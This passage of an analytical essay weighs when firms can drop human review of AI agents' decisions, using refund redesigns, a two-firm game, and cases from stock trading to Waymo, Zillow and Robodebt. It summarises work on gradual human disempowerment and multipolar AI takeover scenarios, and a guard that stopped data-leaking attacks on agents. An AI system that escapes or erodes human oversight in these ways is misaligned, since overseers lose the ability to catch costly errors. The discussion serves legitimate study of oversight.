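Now suppose the error rate is 3% and the average wrong refund is $200. Review is worth $3 per refund but still costs $15, so it is no longer worth doing. The audit costs $300 a week, while reviewing every refund would cost $3,000. It would normally find an error about every two weeks. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 25%, the auditors would expect to find five errors in the first week, and the supplier could have lost at most $40,000 by then. The figures are invented, but they show how a redesign can reverse the decision about review without a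 more capable model.

| Condition | Open-ended task | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for review | Not met | Not met, since the customer can wait a day |
| High volume | Depends on the firm | Unchanged, but needed to repay the cost of the redesign |
| Small bounded loss | Not met | Met for refunds, through the caps |
| Fast outcome feedback | Not met | Met for sums and matches, but not for whether the customer stays |
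| Standardized inputs | Not met | Met after extraction, if the form is accurate |

The ban on refusals matters because the caps limit only what the supplier overpays. A wrongly refused customer might take away business worth far more than $500.

Some companies already divide the work in this way. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for reading invoices, matching them to orders, handling exceptions and managing disputes. It gives an accuracy of at least 90% for reading invoices. If each field had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a form with eight fields would be completely right only 43% of the time, and the checks before matching would need to catch errors in the other 57% of forms.

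Much of this work suits automatic scoring. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an AI-built system decides which of 60 supplier invoices a person should stop and review. Fixed comparisons with known answers make up 80% of the score, and a model's grading of the system's stated reasons makes up the other 20%. But the builder is not given the decision rule and has to get it from the client.

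Someone also has to decide what is fair when no rule exists. The contract may not cover the customer's lost sale, and delivery records can't show who should bear that loss. The supplier could adopt a policy, such as a 5% credit for each day of delay, and the system could apply it. People would make that judgment once instead of in every dispute, but new kinds of claims would keep requiring new judgments.

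Models may be able to help with those claims too. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) studied disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and token holders vote on contested results. Models with access to public information closely matched the final outcomes. But matching a vote does not make a decision fair, and most of those disputes were about what had happened rather than who should bear a loss.

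### Whether safe steps make a safe whole

Mitchell and colleagues objected to agents in general that safe steps can add up to a bad result, and that objection still stands here. A customer who learns about the $500 cap could split a false $3,000 claim into ten claims of $300. If the forged documents matched, the system would pay all ten, and an auditor who looked at one refund at a time might see nothing wrong.

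*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and found that improving one part of an agent system often fails to improve the final result. High scores on separate tasks may not carry over to whole jobs either. In a November 2026 report included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

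Supporters of this view reply that firms can also test the whole process. The supplier could add a monthly limit per customer and run the full process on old disputes whose outcomes it knows. If it ran 300 varied disputes without a serious failure, it could be 95% confident that the rate of serious failures on similar disputes was below about 1%, by the same calculation as for the supply contracts.

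Waghmare and Sufi describe a guard that checks a whole sequence of actions. Once an agent has read data, the guard requires approval before any action that could send data to an unapproved destination. In recorded runs, it would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that treated each action separately. In harmless runs, it added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. All 11 extra catches depended on the designers having anticipated that a visit to a web page could leak data.

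Tests of the whole have the same weakness. Old disputes don't include the tricks customers will invent once they understand the new system, and some losses take a year to appear. The reply is therefore strongest for work with many similar cases and a quick final result, and weaker for the supply contract, which has neither.

A firm could help settle the matter by randomly assigning disputes either to the redesigned process or to an open-ended agent whose actions a person approves. It would then count wrong payments, lost customers and all staff time for at least a year. If the redesigned process passed its checks at every step but lost more money overall than the agent, the objection would be right. If tests of the whole process predicted the later losses well, that would support the reply.

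The firm should also track the share of disputes that still go to employees. If half still did after a year, the redesign would have automated the easy cases and left much of the open-ended work to employees.

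## The view that competition will remove human review whether or not the conditions hold

On this view, a firm's choice about human review depends on what its rivals do, so review can disappear even from work that meets none of the five conditions. Suppose a supplier spends a year testing a redesigned process, while a competitor lets an agent settle every dispute within a minute, accepts the errors and uses the savings to cut prices. The supplier may lose so many customers that it drops its own reviewers before the test ends.

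The argument comes mainly from four works on the gradual loss of human control over the economy and other institutions to AI. They rely mostly on economic reasoning and invented scenarios. In the process they describe, people stop reviewing individual decisions early on, and a reader can accept that step without accepting that the process ends in catastrophe.

### From one firm to a whole market

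Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines the process starting inside a single firm, where people at first check an AI's outputs carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, the firm drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

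A long clean record is a good reason to drop review if errors would have come to light by then, but errors in supply contracts might not have. The firm may also misjudge what its reviewers were worth. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. The benefit of review is hard to measure, because a reviewer's salary appears in the accounts every month but the disputes the reviewer prevented do not.

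On this view, firms that delegate decisions to AI gain an advantage over rivals that keep human review. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resources, so companies that keep strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. If reviewers would rarely improve the AI's decisions, firms already have an ordinary reason to drop review, and competition only makes them do it sooner. The view goes further and claims that firms will drop review even while reviewers are still catching costly errors.

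The advantage can also spread from firm to firm. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which companies with automated management close deals faster and increasingly trade with each other. Banks run by people become too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. The story ends the same way in versions where engineers are automated before managers or where the banks automate themselves. If the stories are realistic, persuading one company to hold back achieves little, because another takes its place.

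Christiano doubts that there will be a clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, so people may not reverse course. They may not take costly countermeasures until they get an unmistakable warning, and if they are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to warn them.

### Cost, speed and selection

These accounts combine three mechanisms that can operate separately. The simplest is cost pressure, because a firm that stops paying reviewers can charge less. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why this cost gap would grow. A human expert needs years of training, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also face taxes and rules on human labor that have few equivalents for AI. Once firms expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in training people to do it, which would make later review more expensive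 and less effective. A lawyer who has never drafted contracts, for example, is a poor judge of them.

Price competition puts little pressure on firms to drop human review when review is a small part of the price. Dropping a $200 review from a $500,000 contract saves 0.04%, which will not win many customers.

The pressure to be fast can be strong even when review is cheap, because a firm with reviewers always answers later than an equally capable rival without them. In the earlier example, review of a supply contract was worth $2,500 and cost $200. Suppose that waiting for the lawyer now loses the firm one deal in ten to a faster rival, and that each deal brings $30,000 in profit. The delay costs an average of $3,000 per deal, which raises the cost of review to $3,200, more than it is worth. Competition has then removed the time for review from work that used to allow days for it. If the rival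 also stops reviewing, neither firm wins deals by being faster, but both bear the extra errors.

Selection can make human review less common even if no firm decides to drop it. Hendrycks borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies them to AI agents, but firms' review policies can meet them too. If nine of ten equal-sized firms keep review and grow 5% a year, while the tenth works without it and grows 20% a year, the tenth will have more than half the market after 17 years, although no firm has changed its policy.

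Rivals would probably copy the fast-growing firm long before seventeen years had passed. Selection can also favor review if unreviewed errors shrink the firms that make them, but it does so poorly when the errors are rare and very large. If working without review carries a 2% chance of a ruinous error each year, about 82% of the firms that try it will get through a decade without one, and they will look better run than their cautious rivals.

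### A game with two firms

A simple game with invented profits shows how firms can end up without human review even though they would all earn more if they all kept it. Firms A and B sell the same service, and each chooses whether to keep review.

| | Both keep review | Only A removes it | Both remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for errors | 100 each | A earns 120, B earns 70 | 90 each |
| Charge of 30 for errors | 100 each | A earns 90, B earns 70 | 60 each |

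When there is no charge and B keeps review, A earns 100 by keeping it too and 120 by removing it. If B removes review instead, A earns 70 by keeping it and 90 by removing it. Removing review therefore earns A an extra 20 whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both remove it and earn 90 each, although they would have earned 100 each if both had kept it.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses the same structure to model users who stop checking AI output. Each user may gain by not checking, but shared standards of knowledge decline.

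Both firms can end up with lower profits without society being worse off. Price cuts can have the same structure, and customers benefit from them. In this game, society loses only if the harm from unreviewed errors exceeds the benefit of the savings and extra speed.

Now suppose a firm that removes review must pay 30 for its own errors. If B keeps review, A earns 100 by keeping it and 90 by removing it. If B removes review, A earns 70 by keeping it and 60 by removing it. Keeping review is now better whatever B does, so both firms keep it. Any charge above 20 has the same effect, because a firm gains 20 from removing review when there is no charge.

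The argument therefore depends on who bears the losses and how soon. If the errors cost 30 but half of that falls on customers, the firm pays 15 and removes review. If the firm pays the full 30 but three years later, and discounts future money at 15% a year, the charge is worth 19.7 today, which is slightly too little to make the firm keep review.

The careful firm can also go bankrupt before its rival's errors become costly. Suppose A has removed review and its errors will cost it nothing until the third year. B keeps review and earns 70 a year before debt payments of 80. With 20 in the bank, B runs out of money after two years, just before its caution would have benefited it.

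Real firms face the choice repeatedly, which gives them another way to avoid the dilemma. If A removes review, it gains 20 in the first year. If B then follows, A earns 10 less than before in every later year, which cancels the gain by the end of the third year. Two patient firms might both keep review for this reason, even without an outside rule. Hila cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which a strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation did well in repeated dilemmas.

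This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, but a firm whose reviewers approve everything looks careful from outside. The threat of retaliation is also weaker in a market with fifty firms, because no single rival's response would hurt A much.

### Who makes the firm pay

Customers, insurers and courts can all impose something like the charge of 30. Customers leave after a bad experience, and courts award damages. An insurer can charge a firm without review a higher premium now for losses it expects in three years. But to set that premium, the insurer needs loss data, which does not yet exist for new kinds of agents.

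Narayanan and Kapoor count on markets and regulation for this discipline, but their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a case where neither worked well. TikTok put pressure on other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Social harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm, whereas a car crash can damage the manufacturer's reputation immediately.

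Agents will make both kinds of error. A bad clause in a signed contract is easy to trace to the firm that wrote it. A customer whose valid complaint an agent refused may never learn that a person would have accepted it. Critch describes a more extreme scenario, in which companies supply goods so cheaply that people struggle to make a legal case that the companies cause harm. Even a successful lawsuit may not recover the full loss, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has.

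Another reply is that review can attract customers. If A's review brought in an extra 25 from buyers who valued it, A would keep it whatever B did. Critch accepts that races to the top have happened and that competition works differently across industries. But here too, buyers cannot easily tell real review from nominal review. B could advertise "human-checked" decisions, give its reviewers ten seconds per case and save most of the cost. Certification would help if auditors checked both whether the firm employed reviewers and how often those reviewers changed an outcome.

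The most direct solution is a rule that binds every rival. A law requiring a day's wait before signing large contracts would remove the pressure to decide quickly, because no firm could gain by answering in a minute. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a related problem, in which firms that replace workers with AI reduce the consumer spending that all firms depend on. The firms automate too much even when they know this, and more competition makes the excess worse. In their model, a tax on automation solves the problem, but private bargaining does not. Although the paper is about layoffs, its result is a reason to doubt that firms would keep voluntary promises to retain human review.

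Hendrycks also favors common rules and wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve new aircraft designs before they enter service, and deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Both sides agree that rules can work but disagree about whether governments will adopt good ones in time and enforce them.

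Kulveit and colleagues expect required human oversight to be mostly a stopgap. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it. In the game, a firm that secretly breaks a rule requiring review gains 20. If inspectors catch one violator in five, the fine must be more than 100 to deter it. Firms that review in name only are harder to catch, so the fine would have to be higher still.

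Countries can also compete by loosening their rules. In one version of Critch's story, automated companies move to countries with lax regulation. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries must loosen their own rules or decline. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that accidents mostly harm the country that permits them, so governments have little reason to race. They point to nuclear power, where the danger of local accidents led to a backlash in many countries instead of a race to build.

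That reply is reasonable for contracts and refunds, where a government's own citizens would bear many of the losses. It does not cover war, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Hendrycks gives the example of leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons but expect certain defeat if their weapons have less autonomy than the enemy's. They might accept the risk even though the losses could be unlimited.

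Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out public resistance, organized opposition and changes in how people see AI. Similar reactions have redirected earlier technologies. A few notorious errors by agents could lead to strikes, boycotts or strict laws well before review disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in any forecast, but neither paper estimates how strong it would be compared with competition.

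### What the view predicts

If competition is the main force, review should disappear first where competition is strongest, even when errors are costly. Suppose customers in the game switch more readily, so that a firm that removes review alone earns 140 and its rival earns 50, with the other numbers unchanged. Removing review now gains a firm 40 whatever its rival does, which exceeds the charge of 30 for errors. Both firms therefore remove it and earn 60 each, although they pay for all their own errors and would have earned 100 each with review. Making firms bear their losses protects review only if those losses exceed what a firm gains by removing review first.

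Neither the view that agents will stay supervised nor the view that firms will redesign the work makes this prediction.

| Situation | Supervision view | Redesign view | Competition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce rivalry, costly errors, no good automatic check | Review stays | Review stays until firms redesign the work | Review goes early |
| Little rivalry, small losses, good automatic checks | Review can go | Review goes early | Review may stay for years |
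| A firm without review suffers a costly error | It brings reviewers back | It adds checks and caps | It stays without review unless its rivals also change |

A fair test has to separate the effect of competition from that of the five conditions, because they often occur together. Stock trading is very competitive, but it also leaves no time for review and shows its results quickly, so its lack of human review fits all three views. A better comparison would hold the task constant. A packaging company with ten close rivals and a water utility with none might both use agents to draft supply contracts, with the same error rate and the same $50,000 loss per error. If the packaging company dropped review years earlier, competition would be the likely reason. If both kept review, or the utility dropped it first to save money, that would be evidence against the view.

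Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would help test the prediction if researchers could compare them across more and less competitive industries. Researchers would also need to record how long reviewers spend on each case, because a firm under pressure may cut a lawyer's review from an hour to a minute well before it removes the lawyer.

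## Whether the five conditions explain where full automation won

The supervision and redesign views both assume that the five conditions explain which decisions machines already make without human review. If so, fully automated decisions should meet most of the conditions, and automation introduced without them should have failed. The table gives scores for ten decisions, each a judgment about a typical case rather than a measurement.

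| Decision | Too little time | High volume | Small bounded loss | Fast feedback | Standardized inputs | Fully automated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising bids, per impression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Card-fraud authorization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Airline seat pricing | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Routine insurance claims | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Often |
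| Electronic trading | Yes | Yes | Yes, through limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer credit scoring | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Content moderation | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Mortgage underwriting | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Driverless taxis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, in mapped areas |
| Point defense against missiles | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, when the crew turns it on |

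Only advertising bids and electronic trading meet all five conditions. Every condition fails outright for at least one decision on the list, so none is strictly necessary. High volume comes closest to being necessary, since only missile defense lacks it.

### Electronic trading, the closest fit

Every trade on an exchange involves two decisions that people once made. Quoting sets the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell, and execution matches an incoming order to a quote. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a dealer called a specialist did both by hand for each stock.

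The NYSE computerized the work around the specialist long before it let a machine complete a trade. From 1976 it sent small orders to the specialist electronically. In 1980 its chairman, Mil Batten, said the exchange's technology respected "the crucial importance of human judgment" in execution. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, specialists still had to press a button to complete trades in the early 1990s, while other markets were perfecting electronic execution. Floor brokers, floor traders and specialists owned the NYSE, and they favored new technology only if it left their position intact.

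The NYSE then gave up per-trade review in stages, according to Hendershott and Moulton's *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (2007). In 2000 it began executing some orders of up to 1,099 shares automatically. In 2003 it automated updates to the best quotes, which specialists had made by hand. Between October 2006 and January 2007 it introduced a system called Hybrid, which raised the limit to one million shares, made automatic execution the default, and let specialists trade through algorithms. Floor traders' share of volume fell from more than half in early 1999 to less than 10% by mid-2007.

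By then the exchange had little choice. The New York Sun's *Floor Brokers Are Braced For Change* reported that the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks had fallen to a three-decade low. A new rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, required brokers to send orders to whichever exchange could automatically execute them at the best price.

Automation gave customers faster trades at a higher cost. Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar stocks on Nasdaq, a rival exchange, before and after each NYSE stock joined Hybrid. Trading costs and short-lived price swings rose on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. One likely reason is that floor traders dealt with the same people every day and could punish anyone who exploited private information, which is harder when trading is anonymous. In a later version of the study, *Automation,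 speed, and stock market quality* (2011), they found that Hybrid cut execution time from 10 seconds to less than one and made prices more efficient.

Trading fits the conditions well. An order contains little more than a stock, a quantity, a price and whether to buy or sell. The market price shows within seconds whether a short-term trade was good. Individual orders are also small. The US futures regulator found that automated orders were smaller than manual ones, according to Finextra's *CFTC issues report on automated futures trading*.

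High-frequency trading, however, has a very high error rate. *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016), which introduced the map of predictability and cost per mistake, rated even this kind of trading as only slightly more predictable than a coin toss and explained its automation by the low cost of each error. Suppose an algorithm wins $1 on 51% of its trades and loses $1 on the rest. It earns an average of only two cents per trade, but with a million independent trades a day it makes about $20,000 and almost never has a losing day. Paying someone to review each trade would cost more than the review could gain.

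### The limits around trading

Small losses can add up very fast. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

In response, the SEC required automatic checks before an order reaches the market. Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. Some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's name without any checks, and the rule ended that practice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists similar checks in more detail and adds controls that operate after a trade. Exchanges can also halt trading, under procedures described in the SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit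 Breakers*.

| Limit | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order is too large, or its price is outside a set range | The system blocks the order |
| Throttle | An algorithm repeats a strategy a set number of times | The system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Position limit | A firm's derivatives holdings reach a set maximum | The firm takes action, such as adjusting or shutting down the algorithm |
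| Kill function | An emergency | The firm cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders at once |
| Single-stock pause | A price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock stops for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |

People still review some orders under this system, but these are now the exceptions rather than ordinary trades. If a European firm wants to submit an order that its own checks have blocked, risk management staff must verify it and a designated person must authorize it. The guidance in *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, includes training traders on when to release an order stopped by a "soft block". Staff must also watch the algorithms as they run, and under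 the European rules an alert must reach them within five seconds of the event.

Regulators imposed many of the limits on losses after firms had automated trading, which complicates the claim that small, bounded losses led to automation. About half of US trades were already high-frequency by 2009, according to the SEC Historical Society. The SEC adopted its pre-trade rule in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In May 2012 it approved the LULD Plan, which contains the current rules for single-stock pauses, as a pilot. Bounded losses may do more to explain why automated trading has lasted than why it began.

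Automation also created much of the time pressure. A specialist could handle an order in 10 seconds, which was fast enough until automated markets elsewhere offered to do it in less than one. This makes the time pressure weaker evidence that a shortage of time causes automation.

### Credit scoring and mortgages

Lenders were among the first businesses to automate decisions, so fast feedback isn't necessary for automation. A credit card company can accept an applicant in seconds but may wait a year or more to learn whether the customer pays. The analytics company Fair Isaac built its first credit scoring system in 1958 and launched the general score now known as FICO in 1989. In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy a large share of American home loans, introduced software that assesses mortgage applications.

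Lenders could do this, even though it takes a long time to learn whether a loan will be repaid, because they had kept records of old loans. A lender today can take 100,000 loans from 2022, with everything it knew about each applicant at the time, and see who has since defaulted. It builds a score from 70,000 of the loans and tests it on the other 30,000. The test gives the lender a good estimate of its error rate before it automates any decisions. For example, the lender might find that 1% of the borrowers in the top tenth of scores defaulted, compared with 15% of those in the bottom tenth.

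Stored outcomes have gaps because a lender can't see whether the applicants it rejects would have paid, unless it approves a few applicants it would normally reject as an experiment. Old loans can also be a poor guide when the economy changes. Many American mortgage models of the mid-2000s relied on data from years of rising house prices, and defaults far exceeded their forecasts once prices fell across the country. Lenders get some early warning when borrowers miss their first payments, but only after they have made the loans.

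The two kinds of lending also differ in how much a mistake can cost. A card company can start a new customer with a $500 limit. A mortgage may be for $400,000, although the lender can sell the house to recover part of a loss. People have kept a larger role in mortgages, as we would expect from the conditions. The software recommends approval or refers the application to an underwriter, and employees usually still check documents such as proof of income before the lender makes the loan.

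Content moderation lacks a different condition, because posts on social media come in every language and format. Companies had little alternative to automation because there were so many posts. Most posts appear immediately without review, so the decision to publish is fully automated, and software removes many of the posts that break the rules. A company can restore a post it removed by mistake, which makes that kind of error less serious. Harm from a post that stayed up is harder to reverse, and companies still employ people for appeals and difficult cases.

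### Driverless taxis

Driving leaves too little time for human review, but an error can kill someone, and streets do not provide standardized inputs. In the 2016 article, Dhar ranked driverless cars among the most predictable tasks, because their physics is well understood, but also among those with the most serious errors. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, still operates at high volume, with 1,528,823 driverless rides completed in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

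Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company calculates that they had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

The comparison uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways. Because crash rates vary by neighborhood, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash its driverless cars were in, regardless of fault. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police, but it makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries.

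The safety data come from Waymo, which benefits from them, although other researchers can check the crash reports and mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the IIHS, a US road safety institute, describes an independent study that found a smaller but still large difference. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

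Neither study establishes how Waymo compares on deaths alone, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The data also include no significant snowfall, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The maps partly substitute for standardized inputs because they limit how much the car has to work out on its own. In unusual situations, a car can also request information from a remote employee.

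The review calculation explains how Waymo can do without a driver even though the losses are large. If each serious-injury crash costs $2 million, these crashes cost about two cents a mile at Waymo's crash rate. If the other injury crashes cost $50,000 each, they add about three cents. A safety driver paid $25 an hour in a car averaging 15 miles an hour costs $1.67 a mile, far more than the five cents or so that the driver could save by preventing every injury. A catastrophic software fault could change this result because it might affect the whole fleet at once.

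A very low error rate has therefore made up for the lack of a small, bounded loss. But these figures come from cars that were already driverless, so Waymo could not have used them to justify removing the driver. It had to rely on supervised driving, simulation and a formal safety argument. An AI agent that handles high-stakes decisions would need similar evidence before a firm stopped reviewing its work.

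### Missile defense

Point defense systems protect a ship or base from missiles in the last seconds before impact. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, combines a radar with a rapid-firing gun. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire without waiting for an order. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last two kilometers in less than seven seconds. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, makes the general point that human oversight helps only if the operator has enough time to react.

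Mistakes by such systems can be lethal. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri and hit the battleship. In 2003, crews of the longer-range Patriot system relied heavily on its automatic target identification and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. But leaving the automatic mode off can also be lethal. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby.

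Navies accept the risk because the realistic alternative is often no defense at all. Whether automatic fire is worth that risk depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose it saves 15 lives on average when a real missile approaches, but the gun also fires at 1% of harmless aircraft and kills two people each time. If one in ten approaching objects is a missile, automatic mode kills 0.18 people for every 15 it saves. If only one in 10,000 is, it kills about 200 for every 15 it saves. This is a good reason for a crew to turn on automatic mode only when it expects an attack. The crew still decides when the gun may fire, even though it no longer approves each shot.

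Missile defense shows that extreme time pressure can be enough to remove review, even when decisions are rare and mistakes can cause huge losses. Few business decisions are comparable, because a firm without time to review a contract can usually decline to sign it.

### Zillow Offers and Robodebt

Successful cases alone can't show whether the conditions matter. Two well-known failures help, because each organization automated a decision that lacked several of them.

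Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its software estimated what a home would sell for some months later, and Zillow based its offers on those estimates. People still inspected homes before a sale closed, so this was not strictly full automation, but the purchases depended heavily on the forecasts. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It also cut the stated value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. In November it announced that it would close the home-buying business and lay off about a quarter of its staff. The division lost $881 million that year.

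Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. Each error could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Zillow learned of it only months later, after buying thousands more homes. Sellers' private knowledge makes the problem worse for any company that buys homes at prices set by a model. Suppose two houses look identical in the data, but one is worth $320,000 and the other, which has a damp basement, is worth $280,000. A model that offers $300,000 for each is right on average, but only the owner of the damp house accepts.

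Zillow had years of past home sales to learn from, much as lenders had past loans. Such records were more useful to lenders because lenders mainly need to rank borrowers by risk, and that ranking changes slowly. Zillow needed to predict actual prices six months ahead, and its planned profit on each home was only a few percent of the price, so a forecast that was 5% too high could turn that profit into a loss.

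Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would treat that person as having earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year, and could demand repayment of benefits the person had been entitled to.

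Government staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking employers for records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay that money, drop the remaining claims and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

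Robodebt met two of the conditions, since it had very high volume and the tax data came in a standard format. But the data were annual totals, which cannot show what someone earned in a particular two weeks. The department could have found this out before launch by testing the method on old cases in which staff had obtained the payslips.

Feedback arrived but did not stop the scheme. Tribunals rejected some of the debts, but the department did not appeal, so the rulings attracted little attention. An official inquiry later found that the department's former head had delayed giving the minister advice that averaging income was unlawful. Fast feedback is of little use if the people who receive it have reasons to ignore it. Competition cannot explain this case either, because the department had no rivals and the government's motive was to save money.

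### Which conditions matter most

High volume mainly helps, because it provides data and spreads set-up costs over more decisions, but it also multiplies the harm when the method is wrong, as it did in Robodebt. A shortage of time is a strong reason to remove human review, but it is not evidence that the machine will decide well. Firms also automate insurance claims and credit applications, where they have plenty of time, because machines are cheaper.

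The other three conditions matter more, but each has substitutes. Lenders used the recorded outcomes of past loans instead of fast feedback. Waymo made up for the large loss a single error can cause with a very low error rate, and handled unstandardized streets with sensors, maps and a restricted area. Trading firms and regulators set limits to keep small losses from adding up to a huge one. These substitutes took years of work and a lot of data, so a firm can't assume a new task will have one.

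The five conditions seem to reflect two underlying requirements. An organization needs a sound estimate of how often the system will be wrong on the cases it will face, and it must be able to bear the loss if that estimate is too low. Zillow's estimate failed when the market changed, and the company had bought too many homes to absorb the error without a large loss. The Australian government either never made a sound estimate or did not act on one. The successful businesses in the table generally met both requirements, although mortgage lenders fell far short on both before 2008. Missile defense meets them only in the sense that doing nothing would be worse.

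This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The ten decisions are on the list because people already know how their automation turned out, and that knowledge can bias the scoring. Zillow could never have lost more than it paid for the homes, while a trading firm without working limits can lose everything it has, as Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, nearly did in 2012. But a scorer who knows that automated trading succeeded and Zillow failed could easily call the trading losses "bounded" and Zillow's "unbounded".

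The conditions also tend to occur together. Advertising bids are fast, frequent, cheap and standardized, so their success can't show which of these features mattered. Five conditions, each met or not, can combine in 32 ways, and ten cases cover only a few. Even the unusual cases differ from the rest in other ways. Missile defense, for example, lacks high volume, but it is also run by a military that accepts risks no insurer would.

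A list of successful automation leaves out decisions that met the conditions but stayed with people, and these would be especially informative. In the 1990s, for example, the NYSE still relied on human specialists to execute trades while other markets traded electronically. Radiology may be another example.

A fairer test would start with a list of tasks written before anyone knew the results, such as the job descriptions used by banks, insurers and government offices in 1990. Raters who did not know what happened next would score each task on the five conditions, using only information from that time. Researchers would then check which tasks had lost human review by 2020 and which organizations had brought it back. If the scores predicted these results no better than labor costs or the strength of competition did, the five conditions would only describe famous successes and would be a poor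 guide to what will happen with agents.

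## Whether language models remove the need for standardized inputs

Before language models, a firm that wanted a machine to make a decision usually had to put the facts into a fixed format first, as card networks did for payments. The format let simple software read the data, and it also limited what a message could contain. A payment message can't include a question, an apology or a personal story, so a bank's past error rate remains a fair guide to its future error rate.

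A firm's overall error rate is an average across the types of case it receives, weighted by how common each type is. The rate can rise when hard types become more common, even if the system gets no worse at any type. Fixed formats kept the mix steady partly by turning hard cases away. An online form with a field for the delivery date accepts "2026-12-14" but rejects "whenever the road reopens", and the customer then has to phone someone.

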